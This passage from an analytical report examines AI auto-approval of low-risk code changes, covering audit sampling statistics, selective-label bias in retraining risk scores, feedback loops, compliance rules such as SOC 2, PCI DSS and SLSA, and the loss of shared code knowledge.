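Rewind comes closest to such an audit. North says its quarterly review includes a "sampled read" of the AI reviewer's comments to check whether the AI's behaviour has drifted. He doesn't give the sample size or the results. Reading only the comments could also miss faults in approved code that the AI failed to mention.

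North also reports that when people reviewed changes the AI had approved, they agreed with it about 99% of the time. Rewind had required 90% agreement before it let the AI's approvals count. Agreement, like accuracy, is a weak test when nearly all changes are harmless. If an AI approved all 10,000 of the hypothetical organisation's changes and reviewers objected only to the 45 harmful ones they noticed, they would agree with it 99.5% of the time.

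Vercel has the most informative numbers. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. Using a slightly more cautious formula than 3/n, Vercel calculates an upper bound of 0.6% on the first group's revert rate, below the 1% limit it had set. But the revert rate doesn't count harmful changes that nobody has noticed. The two groups also weren't chosen at random, because engineers could ask for a review. If software had picked the 513 at random and hidden their low-risk label from reviewers, similar reviewing effort could have produced a real audit.

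The other accounts offer less evidence. Intercom had no reverts in a pilot of just over 100 AI-approved changes, but the true revert rate could still be almost 3%. In the next stage, AI both wrote and approved 497 changes over four weeks, but Intercom gives no separate revert figure for them. Customer.io's 500 changes without an incident have the same limits as Vercel's figures. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) reports that the median wait for a first approval at Ona fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, but gives no figures for defects. Before writing its policy, Ona spent two weeks noting which changes human reviewers approved without adding anything. Those notes show which reviews had no visible result, but not whether the changes had faults.

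RADAR's deferred reviews aren't a random sample, because Meta waives them for changes that meet its strictest criteria. RADAR could send a random 1% of everything it lands to an auditor. It peaked at 25,000 reviews a day, and about 62% of the changes it reviews land, so this would mean about 155 audits a day at peak volume. If auditors found no harmful changes in twenty days at that rate, the upper bound on the share of landed changes that are harmful would fall to about 0.1%.

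### Auditing before or after landing

An auditor can read a sampled change before or after it lands. A change sampled before it lands looks like any other in the queue, so the audit is easier to hide, and a fault that the auditor finds never reaches customers. But one low-risk change in 20 would wait for a person, and authors couldn't predict which. The organisation also has to leave these changes out when it calculates how often unread changes cause incidents, since somebody has read them.

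Auditing changes after they land delays no one, so auditors can take their time and look at how the code behaves in production. But by then a fault may already have done damage. An auditor may also have heard about an incident, which makes the cause look obvious and inflates the catch rate. The review tool can reduce this problem by showing the change as it stood before it landed and hiding later history.

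Auditing changes before they land seems better where harm would be hard to undo, and during the first months, when the organisation knows least about its triage. Later, it could do most audits in the days after changes land. Whenever it switches between the two, it should measure the auditors' catch rate again, because a change in the number of problems found might come from the auditors and not from triage.

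### Fixing the rule for tightening in advance

Managers who like fast approvals can find an excuse for almost any single miss, so the organisation should decide how it will respond to the results before seeing them. North says Rewind made its criteria objective so that nobody, including him, could press ahead out of enthusiasm.

Suppose the hypothetical organisation audits 300 randomly chosen changes a month, its auditors catch half of the harmful ones they review, and it counts those catches every half-year. At the usual rate of 0.2% harmful changes, the auditors will find an average of 1.8 in 1,800 audits. The table shows how often the organisation would tighten its threshold under different rules.

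| Tighten after finding | Harmful rate still 0.2% | Rate has doubled to 0.4% | Rate has tripled to 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 harmful changes | 27% | 70% | 91% |
| 4 harmful changes | 11% | 48% | 79% |
| 5 harmful changes | 4% | 29% | 63% |

The choice depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose tightening means approving only the safest 50% of changes instead of the safest 60%, so that people review another 1,000 a month. If the rate is still 0.2%, the extra reviews cost about $15,000 a month more than they save. If the rate has tripled and the additional harm is spread evenly, they save about $75,000 a month more than they cost. Missing a tripling is therefore much more expensive than a false alarm, which favours acting after three finds.

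The organisation can tighten triage as soon as auditors confirm the third harmful change, without waiting for the half-year to end. This causes no additional false alarms because the count can't later fall. Even one harmful change found in the audit still calls for the same repairs as any other miss.

Loosening the threshold again should take stronger evidence. The organisation could require six months with no more than one find, which would happen about 46% of the time at the usual rate and 3% of the time at triple that rate. This rule would often keep the stricter threshold in place longer than necessary.

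## Retraining the score when only some changes were inspected

A risk score needs retraining as coding tools and habits change, most obviously on recent data. Once triage is running, it affects which faults those data include. At the hypothetical organisation, people read 4,000 of each month's changes before they land and nobody reads the other 6,000, so a fault is much more likely to be recorded if it is in one of the 4,000.

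### The bail problem

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. The usual example is bail, where an American judge decides whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. The court finds out if a released defendant commits another crime or misses the court date, but nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have done either.

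The gap would matter less if judges decided at random, but they act on information that isn't in the database. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but one threatens a witness in the courtroom. The judge jails him and releases the other, who stays out of trouble. A model trained on the known outcomes rates people with this file as safe and recommends releasing both. It also looks accurate when tested, because the test data leave out jailed defendants too. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded information makes both the predictions and their evaluation misleading.

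Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), when they asked whether an algorithm could predict better than judges. They relied partly on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. In one of their simulations, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

Lakkaraju and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler comparison, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 100 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 90. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 reoffend. To compare a model with the strict judge, researchers would:

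1. Take the 90 people whom the lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known.
2. Have the model rank them by risk.
3. Remove the riskiest 20, as if the model had jailed them. That leaves 70, as many as the strict judge released.
4. Count how many of the 70 reoffended. If the number is 8, the model did better than the strict judge.

Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 alike, and the outcomes for all 70 people are known because the lenient judge released them. But the method can only test a model that jails more people than the most lenient judge does. It also can't test the model's decisions on the 10 people the lenient judge jailed, some of whom the model might have released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and reports that Lakkaraju and colleagues used it to show that algorithms can outperform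 some judges.

### How review changes its own labels

Code review distorts the records in two ways. Reviewers find faults that would otherwise go unrecorded, and they keep incidents out of the records by preventing them.

If triage sends the change that removes the check on invoices to a person who notices the problem, the organisation has a record of a harmful change. If the change lands unread and nobody exploits the hole before the waiting period ends, it gets the label "harmless". An analyst can see which outcomes are missing from the bail data, because a jailed defendant's outcome is blank. The gap is harder to see in the code data, where a change that three people studied can have the same label as one that nobody opened.

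A reviewer who is sent a change may study it or approve it without reading it. The training data should record which happened, as far as comments and viewing time can show. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out a similar complication in bail, where the judge may set an amount and the defendant then pays it or doesn't.

Preventing incidents has a larger effect on a score trained on incidents. Suppose reviewers catch half of the 88 harmful changes they see and get them fixed, and every harmful change that lands causes an incident. Only 44 of the 4,000 changes sent to people then cause incidents, so the group's apparent rate of harm falls from 2.2% to 1.1%, while the rate among low-risk changes stays at 0.2%. The riskier group is 11 times as dangerous as the low-risk group, but a score retrained on these incidents would underestimate the ratio as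 5.5.

Retraining on incidents distorts the score most where reviewers catch the largest share of harmful changes. Suppose 2.2% of changes are harmful in both the payments code and the search code, but reviewers catch 90% of the harmful payments changes and 20% of the harmful search changes. The incident rate will be 0.22% for payments and 1.76% for search. The retrained score could then rate payments changes as low-risk because reviewers had caught most of the harmful ones. Without those reviews, the payments incident rate would be 2.2%.

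An organisation can avoid part of this by keeping every version of a change. If a reviewer spots the mistake about cents, the records will then contain both the harmful version with 50 and the corrected one with 5,000. A model that reads code can learn from the pair, but a regression based on files and size can't, because it gives both versions the same score. If the organisation keeps only the version that was merged, the fault will be missing from the training data.

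Medicine has a similar problem. If a doctor limits treatment because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient could have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies such predictions for neurological patients, using experts' judgements of what would have happened. Software engineers have an advantage because they can run a rejected change in a test system and see whether it fails.

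### What software studies have found

The closest software research concerns testing. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Test Strategies on Online Optimization* (Hamamoto, Monden and colleagues, 2024) examines a system that chooses among four defect prediction methods by comparing their predictions with test results. Developers test a module (a part of a program) less thoroughly if the system predicts that it is clean. They may then miss its defects and record it as clean, so the wrong prediction counts as correct.

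The researchers illustrate this with two defective modules at the start of testing. One prediction method predicts that both are defective, and another predicts that both are clean. If the system follows the second, the modules get only light testing, which finds no defects, and the records show the wrong method as perfect and the right one as useless. To counter this, the system can treat about 10% of modules as defective at the start, whatever the prediction, so that those modules get thorough tests.

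Their experiment on six sets of project data mainly compared different orders in which developers could test modules. Starting with the modules that a method had predicted to be defective worked best. This approach found 7% more defects than ordinary prediction methods on at least five of the six datasets, for about 4% more testing effort. But the researchers assumed how often light testing misses a defect, setting the chance at 90% for a module that got a tenth of the usual effort. The study therefore shows that the distortion could lead an organisation to choose the wrong model, but not how strong the distortion is in practice.

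Studies that measure the effect in code review are hard to find, so the concern rests on arithmetic and on research from other fields.

### Runaway feedback

The distortion can also grow each time an organisation retrains the score. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this for software that decides where to send police. Officers find crime only where they go, and the software learns from what they find.

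They modelled the process with an urn of red and black balls, which stand for past crimes in two areas. Each day the software draws a ball and sends an officer to that area. If the officer finds a crime, the software returns the ball with another of the same colour. If not, it returns only the ball.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and the starting balls affect which values are likely. With three red and two black, the final share averages 60% red, though black has a 31% chance of ending up in the majority. The police could patrol forever without discovering that the crime rates are equal. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the software eventually sends every officer to the second area.

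In a simulation based on drug crime in two Oakland neighbourhoods, the correct split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to one neighbourhood, but under the urn model all of them ended up there. Counting crimes that residents report reduces this error, because residents call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives that neighbourhood about 60% of patrols, which is much closer but still too high.

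Faults that reviewers find in code are like crimes that officers discover, and incidents are like crimes that residents report. Suppose the hypothetical organisation's 10,000 changes are split equally between checkout and account pages, with 50 harmful changes a month in each area. Reviewers have time to read 4,000 changes and catch half the harmful ones they read. Within each area, the changes they read are no riskier than the others. The organisation sets each area's score by the number of faults reviewers found there the previous month. The scores start at 60 for checkout and 40 for account pages, perhaps because checkout had more faults in some earlier year.

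If reviewers divide their time in proportion to the scores, they read 2,400 checkout changes and find 12 faults, and read 1,600 account changes and find 8. The new scores are again 60 and 40. Apart from chance variation, the scores stay the same every month, so the organisation never learns that the two areas are equally risky.

Triage usually gives the riskiest changes more than a proportional share of the reading. The next table assumes that reviewers divide their time in proportion to the squares of the scores, so with scores of 60 and 40, checkout gets 69% of the reading.

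| Month | Scores (checkout : account) | Checkout changes read | Faults found there | Account changes read | Faults found there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 : 40 | 2,769 | 13.8 | 1,231 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 69 : 31 | 3,340 | 16.7 | 660 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 84 : 16 | 3,850 | 19.2 | 150 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 96 : 4 | 3,994 | 20.0 | 6 | 0.0 |

By the fourth month, almost nobody reads changes to the account pages. About 50 harmful changes land there each month, compared with 30 in checkout.

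A score trained only on incidents would move the other way. If every harmful change that lands causes an incident, the account pages will now get higher risk scores, and reviewers will move there. Checkout will then have more incidents, and reviewers will move back. This back-and-forth is less dangerous than a runaway loop because reviewers eventually return to the neglected area, but they return only after incidents there have harmed customers. Meta's Diff Risk Score learns from incidents, so this is the pattern to look for there.

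Retraining on both faults found in review and incidents helps, but not always enough. Suppose engineers trace a third of the harmful changes that land to an incident, as in the audit example. In the fourth month, checkout would have 20 faults found in review and 10 incidents, while the account pages would have about 17 incidents. If the organisation sends all its reviewers to the area with more recorded faults, they will stay in checkout indefinitely. If it instead starts again from scores of 60 and 40 and divides reviewers' time in proportion to the scores, the scores move to about 53 and 47 after one month and 51 and 49 after two.

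Real scores should be less prone to this than the urn model, which represents each area only by a count. A model that takes code as input can apply what it learned from a checkout fault to the account pages. Ensign and colleagues also assumed that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, and they warn that their remedy might not work without that assumption.

### Reading some changes whatever their score

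The most reliable remedy is to have people read a random share of the low-risk changes. Auditors already do this, so adding their results to the training data takes little extra work. However, a year of 300 audits a month includes only about seven harmful changes, and auditors who catch half would find three or four, which is enough for a rough check on a retrained score but too few to train one.

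Lenders face the same choice, since they find out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. IBM Research (2021) explains that lenders commonly update a model using only the applicants they accepted, which may leave them with a poor rule for approving loans. Accepting some doubtful applicants provides better data but leads to bad loans. IBM's method weighs those losses against the value of better decisions later. By the same reasoning, an organisation should audit most heavily in the first months of triage, when it has the most time to use what it learns.

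A random audit takes reviewing time but puts no customers at risk. The opposite experiment, landing some high-risk changes unread, would measure how many incidents review prevents. If the hypothetical organisation did this with 1,000 of its 4,000 high-risk changes, about 11 more harmful changes would reach production. At $50,000 each, they would cost $550,000, while the skipped reviews would save $60,000.

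People could also apply a retrained score to changes that landed unread and inspect the ones it now rates as risky. *The Impact of Defect (Re) Prediction on Software Testing* (2024) proposes something similar for testing, where developers retest modules in which they may have missed defects. Faults found in these inspections are worth repairing but shouldn't count towards the audit's estimate.

### Weighting by the chance of inspection

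If people read every high-risk change but only one low-risk change in 20, a fault found in a low-risk change should count 20 times in training. This is the inverse-probability weighting that auditors use. Ensign and colleagues apply the same idea by discarding records. If police spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in the other, the software drops 90% of the crimes they find in the first area and 10% of those in the second. Areas with equal crime rates then contribute equally to the remaining records. In their simulations, this brought the urn model close to the correct split.

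The weights should apply only to faults that people found by reading. People learn of an incident whether or not anyone inspected the change, so counting an incident from an unread change 20 times would make low-risk changes look far too dangerous. Weighting also doesn't account for incidents that review prevented.

The calculation takes almost no effort if the software stores each change's chance of inspection when it makes the decision. Engineers may be unable to reconstruct that chance after the thresholds have moved. The assumptions are the main difficulty. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for a precise estimate. Every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label, and among cases that look the same in the data, that chance must not depend on the outcome.

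The first condition fails when an organisation never inspects some group of changes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of defendants who are ineligible for bail. Reweighting can't account for these defendants because there are no observed outcomes to weight.

The second condition fails when engineers ask for reviews because of something that the data don't contain. Suppose 100 low-risk changes look alike in the records. Engineers feel uneasy about 20 of the changes they wrote and ask for a review, and reviewers find that 4 are harmful. The other 80 are merged without review, and 1 of them is harmful. Because a fifth of the changes were reviewed, each harmful change found gets a weight of 5, which gives an estimate of 20 harmful changes when there are 5. If software had picked the 20 at random, the estimate would have been correct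 on average.

When the conditions don't hold, it is safer to calculate a range. From the records in this example, we can conclude only that between 4 and 84 of the changes are harmful. If the organisation assumes that the other changes are no riskier than the ones authors worried about, the range narrows to 4 to 20. That is still wide, so it makes sense to calculate weights only from random audits.

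### Using differences between reviewers

Some reviewers are stricter than others, so an organisation could try comparing them as Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges, which needs no extra reviews. It would check the outcomes of changes that a lenient reviewer approved, and test whether the score would have stopped the harmful ones better than a stricter reviewer did.

Comparing strict and lenient reviewers requires random assignment, which is rare in code review. Google requires approval from an owner of the code, and Meta recommends reviewers partly for their experience with the files. If the strictest reviewer also gets the most dangerous changes, her approvals may cause more incidents than anyone else's. Assigning reviewers at random would fix the comparison, but some changes would go to people who don't know the code.

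Strictness must also mean roughly the same thing for everyone. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* discusses how methods based on judges' severity can fail, for example when judges care about several things and apply different standards to different defendants. One code reviewer may be strict about security and relaxed about speed, while another is the opposite. The organisation would learn little about which harmful changes they let through by calling either of them "stricter".

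Even with random assignment, each reviewer would have approved few harmful changes. If 20 reviewers share the 4,000 changes and 44 harmful ones land, the average is about two per reviewer. The method also provides no information about the 6,000 changes that had no reviewer.

### Counting the faults that reviewers caught

The direct way to correct for prevented incidents is to label a change harmful when a reviewer catches a serious fault in it. If reviewers caught 44 harmful changes and another 44 caused incidents, counting both brings the group's rate back to 2.2%.

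Someone has to separate those 44 faults from the other problems reviewers raise. If reviewers asked for revisions to 400 changes, mostly over names and design, counting all 400 as harmful would put the apparent rate of harm above 10%. The reviewer could answer one extra question, such as "What would have happened if this had landed?", and an engineer could test the doubtful cases. Checking 400 objections at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours a month, so it would help to filter out the trivial ones first.

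Reviewers can also all be wrong in the same way. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines observed outcomes with experts' decisions where the experts tend to agree. In simulations with selective labels, this worked better than the alternatives in every case except the method's known failure mode. But agreement is poor evidence when experts share a mistaken belief. If every reviewer distrusts a harmless library, the retrained score will overstate the risk of changes that use it.

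Faults caught in review also come only from changes that people read, so counting those faults can start the runaway loop. The table shows the hypothetical organisation's data if reviewers catch half of the 88, engineers trace incidents back to a third of the harmful changes that land, and auditors find every fault in the changes they sample.

| Labels used for retraining | Apparent rate, sent to people | Apparent rate, low-risk | Ratio |
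|---|---|---|---|
| Traced incidents only | 0.37% | 0.07% | 5.5 |
| Incidents and faults caught in review | 1.5% | 0.07% | 22 |
| The same, plus weighted audits of low-risk changes | 1.5% | 0.2% | 7 |
| The same, plus weighted audits of changes people approved | 2.2% | 0.2% | 11 |

The true ratio is 11. Incidents alone make it look half as large. Adding the faults caught in review makes it look twice as large, and a score retrained on that data would direct even more attention to the kinds of change that people already read. Only the method in the last row gives the right rates for both groups. That method would cost $36,000 at 300 audits of each group a month, and a single month's estimate would still be very uncertain.

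## Keeping responsibility, compliance and shared knowledge

Even if triage let through no extra faults, an organisation would lose some of the knowledge people share through review when they stopped reading 6,000 changes a month. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but reviews were less about defects than people expected. Reviews also helped engineers learn from each other, keep track of their team's work and find better ways to solve problems.

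Review also means a second person can answer for a change, and it leaves a record for auditors. AI-written code can weaken that person's role. Duma and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that people involved in AI-written pull requests often steer the agent instead of checking its code independently. Someone who steers the agent and then approves its code is more like an author than a second reader.

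### What the rules require

Some rules require a person to approve each change, while others require a control, meaning a procedure that the organisation has adopted, always follows and can prove it followed.

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's assessment of how well a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. The assessment uses the *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023) from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Criterion CC8.1, quoted in Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve its software changes, but doesn't specify that a person must do so. Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the criteria don't define the controls.

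The AICPA also publishes "points of focus" for each criterion. A company doesn't need a control for every one, according to the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023). However, Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* calls it critical that nobody can approve or test their own work. An AI reviewer could probably meet that condition if code authors can't alter its instructions, but the company would have to persuade its auditor. Practice is still unsettled, and in the forum post *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, someone considering AI-only review asks how other companies define "approval".

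Mirage worked out its approach with its auditors. Changes to listed files, such as those for login, infrastructure or database structure, need approval from a person other than the author. Claude reviews the rest, and anything short of a clear approval blocks the merge. A bot account records each verdict as a formal GitHub review. Every week, people read all the changes that Claude approved. At the hypothetical organisation, people would still have to read 6,000 merged changes each month, so this process would save waiting time but little reviewing time unless they read the changes faster.

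The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of American public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. It has no rule about code review, so companies and auditors have had to work out how it applies to software. The Garnet Wiki, an unofficial guide for engineers, gives a common interpretation: the person who writes code can't also approve and deploy it, and the company must keep a record of who did what. An automated reviewer might be able to provide that separation, but Meta keeps code covered by the act out of RADAR.

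The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, requires companies that handle card data to review their custom software. According to WithPCI, a reference site, they may use "manual or automated processes, or a combination of both". Stricter conditions apply only to manual review. According to WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the author of the code, and management must approve the change before release.

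The shop's payments change would therefore need fewer human approvals if only software reviewed it. The council probably had code scanners in mind, so a shop relying on a language model might have to convince its assessor that the model finds security holes. Even if the assessor agreed, the potential loss from a payments fault would still justify a human review.

SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering, is the strictest. At the highest of the four levels in its Source track, two "trusted persons", whom SLSA defines as humans, must agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers, so if a coding agent submits a change under its own account, two people have to review it.

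An organisation can make an exception for a "trusted robot", such as a program that moves code between repositories, and let it merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. It can do this only in defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence the robot's code. Stretching this exception to cover every low-risk change would defeat the purpose of the level, which is partly to stop a malicious insider, who would try to make a harmful change look routine. The low incident rates that companies report for automatic approval come mostly from changes by honest authors, so they are weak evidence about this threat.

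| Rule | Must a person approve each change? | What the organisation has to show |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Not by its wording | It authorises, tests and approves changes through controls it has chosen |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Not by its wording, though companies often require it | Its controls over financial reporting work |
| PCI DSS, automated review | No | It reviewed its custom code |
| PCI DSS, manual review | Yes, a reviewer and management | Both approved before release |
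| SLSA, highest source level | Yes, two people have to agree | Its system enforced this, apart from defined exceptions |

### Ona's low-risk policy

Ona's policy shows how a company can set up such a control. As Stark describes it, a change counts as low-risk only if it has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and doesn't touch any of these:

- protobuf files, which define the format of data that programs exchange
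- database migrations, which alter the structure of stored data
- infrastructure or the configuration of automated builds and tests
- authentication or authorisation logic
- audit logging or monitoring

An AI agent checks a change against the criteria, reviews the code and explains its decision in a comment. It can send the change to a person even if it meets every criterion. The free-delivery change meets them all, and the shop's payments change might too, because the criteria don't cover prices or payments. A shop would have to add those. The change that removes the invoice check should go to a person if the agent recognises the check as authorisation logic.

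Authors may not classify their own changes, because they would be tempted to call them low-risk. The Head of Product Design and Engineering must approve any change to the criteria, the evaluation logic or the agent's instructions. Replacing the AI model counts as a material change to the policy. This caution is right, even though Stark also claims that the system would still work with a different model as long as the governance stayed in place. A new model can miss faults that the old one caught, even with the same instructions, so it needs a silent trial before it approves anything.

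At Ona, a person always clicks the merge button, and the company treats that click as the approval event for SOC 2. But Stark says the process saves time because engineers get approval while they still have the change in mind and merge it immediately. The person who merges is therefore often the author, which leaves the AI agent as the only independent reviewer. Ona says this complies with SOC 2, but it would not satisfy a rule that someone other than the author must approve.

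The click may not involve much thought either. In the four weeks after automatic approval began, 43 contributors merged 4,149 changes, or about five per person per working day. In the four weeks before, 39 contributors merged 1,316. Some of the increase probably comes from splitting the same work into more pieces, since Stark says engineers now write smaller changes.

### Who answers for an automatic approval

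Contracts and courts determine who pays for a failure. An organisation should also decide in advance who will repair the code and who will correct the process.

The author is the obvious person to answer for the code itself. PyTorch says "Unreviewed code does not mean unowned code", and holds the person who runs the AI tool accountable for what it produces. Its planned version of RADAR will approve changes only from maintainers who can already approve edits to the same files. An author who knows she will have to fix any faults also has a reason to read what her agent wrote.

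However, authors who can't classify their own changes don't decide which ones skip review by another person. Whoever owns the policy is responsible for that decision, which at Ona means the executive who approves the criteria. Anthropic gives teams more of the responsibility in its security reviews of new projects. A team can approve its own project if Claude rates the launch as low-risk enough. The team is then accountable for the approval, but it also has an interest in launching.

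The vendor of an AI reviewer can be held responsible for whether the product works as described, and should tell customers when the model is updated. But the vendor doesn't choose which of a customer's code changes skip human review, or know how much harm a failure would do. Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs, so customers can't treat its approval as a guarantee.

In the free-delivery case, the developer would correct the price and her test, while the policy owner would ask why pricing code could skip human review. If the AI reviewer had caught similar mistakes until the vendor updated the model without notice, the shop would also have a complaint against the vendor. To work out who was responsible, the shop needs to record the author, policy version, model version and verdict for every automatic approval.

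### What reviewers say about AI-written changes

Rahman and colleagues' survey suggests that reviewers care a lot about who owns a change. The 239 practitioners rated how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The first two columns of figures show the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written | Respondents who rated the AI version lower |
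|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% |
| Restructuring that leaves behaviour as it was | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% |

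The gap is largest for restructuring, which is on the safe list of Meta's AI reviewer. Respondents may doubt an AI tool's claim that behaviour hasn't changed, and passing tests doesn't prove it. A tool like Uber's, which compares the structure of the code before and after a change, could verify some of these claims. For riskier code, the gaps are small mainly because few respondents would accept either version without an explanation.

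The gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI-written changes always came second and asked about *human* explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds. Reviewers may also be less strict at work than in a survey, since the GitHub reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study approved more AI-written changes over time.

Before reviewing an AI-written change, 41.8% of respondents wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 32.2% wanted an explicit statement of ownership. In 61% of the 128 usable answers to a question about effort, respondents said or implied that AI use was acceptable if the submitter understood and took responsibility for the result. In only 17% did they stress that the same standards should apply however the code was produced.

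Many open-source projects have similar rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. Automatic approval removes the reviewer who would ask who owns the change, so the software should not approve a change that has no named owner.

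### Who still knows the code

AI-written changes can reduce learning even when people review them. Of the survey's 195 usable answers about communication, 28% described a more direct style with less teaching. One respondent wrote that "human reviews require empathy and explaining things so the author learns", while reviews of AI-written code were "purely transactional".

Triage reduces learning further because only the author sees the low-risk changes. If an author and one reviewer used to know each of the hypothetical organisation's 10,000 monthly changes, that made 20,000 pairs of a person and a change they knew. When 6,000 changes no longer have a human reviewer, the total falls to 14,000. If agents wrote half of those 6,000 and the developers who submitted them didn't read them either, it falls to 11,000, and 3,000 changes that nobody has read enter the codebase each month.

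The actual loss is probably smaller, because a reviewer who approves a change without reading it learns nothing, and there is little to learn from a corrected comment. But fifty small edits can make a file unfamiliar to the people who used to know it. It is also risky for only one person to know the code. If each engineer has a 10% chance of leaving within a year, the organisation has a 10% chance of losing knowledge that one person holds, but only a 1% chance if two people hold it and their departures are independent.

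Adams and colleagues claim that the trade-off between faster review and shared knowledge is "currently favorable" at Meta, though they say this may change as RADAR handles more changes. They cite a network analysis and explain that RADAR's changes differ in kind from those people usually review. The explanation is plausible for removing unused code, but they don't give the analysis's method or any figures. An analysis of who reviews whose work could also miss the main problem, since two engineers may review each other's changes often and still be unable to explain a file that agents have rewritten.

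An organisation can use its existing records to check whether knowledge of its code is still shared. For each important file, it can count the current engineers who have written or commented on a change to it in the past six months, leaving out those who only approved changes. If the number falls from three to one, another engineer should study the file before the remaining expert leaves. The organisation could also ask someone who didn't write a recent change to explain it or fix a bug deliberately added to it.

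PyTorch plans to have the owner of an area endorse changes there before they merge. If the owner doesn't respond in time, ordinary review is enough. This keeps at least one person informed about the whole area, but it brings back some of the waiting that automatic approval removes. Random audits can also keep people informed if the auditors might later have to maintain the code. However, 300 audits a month cover only 5% of the low-risk changes. For the rest, the software could send each owner a weekly summary of changes to their files. The owner would still have to read some of the code, because a summary can repeat the author's mistakes.
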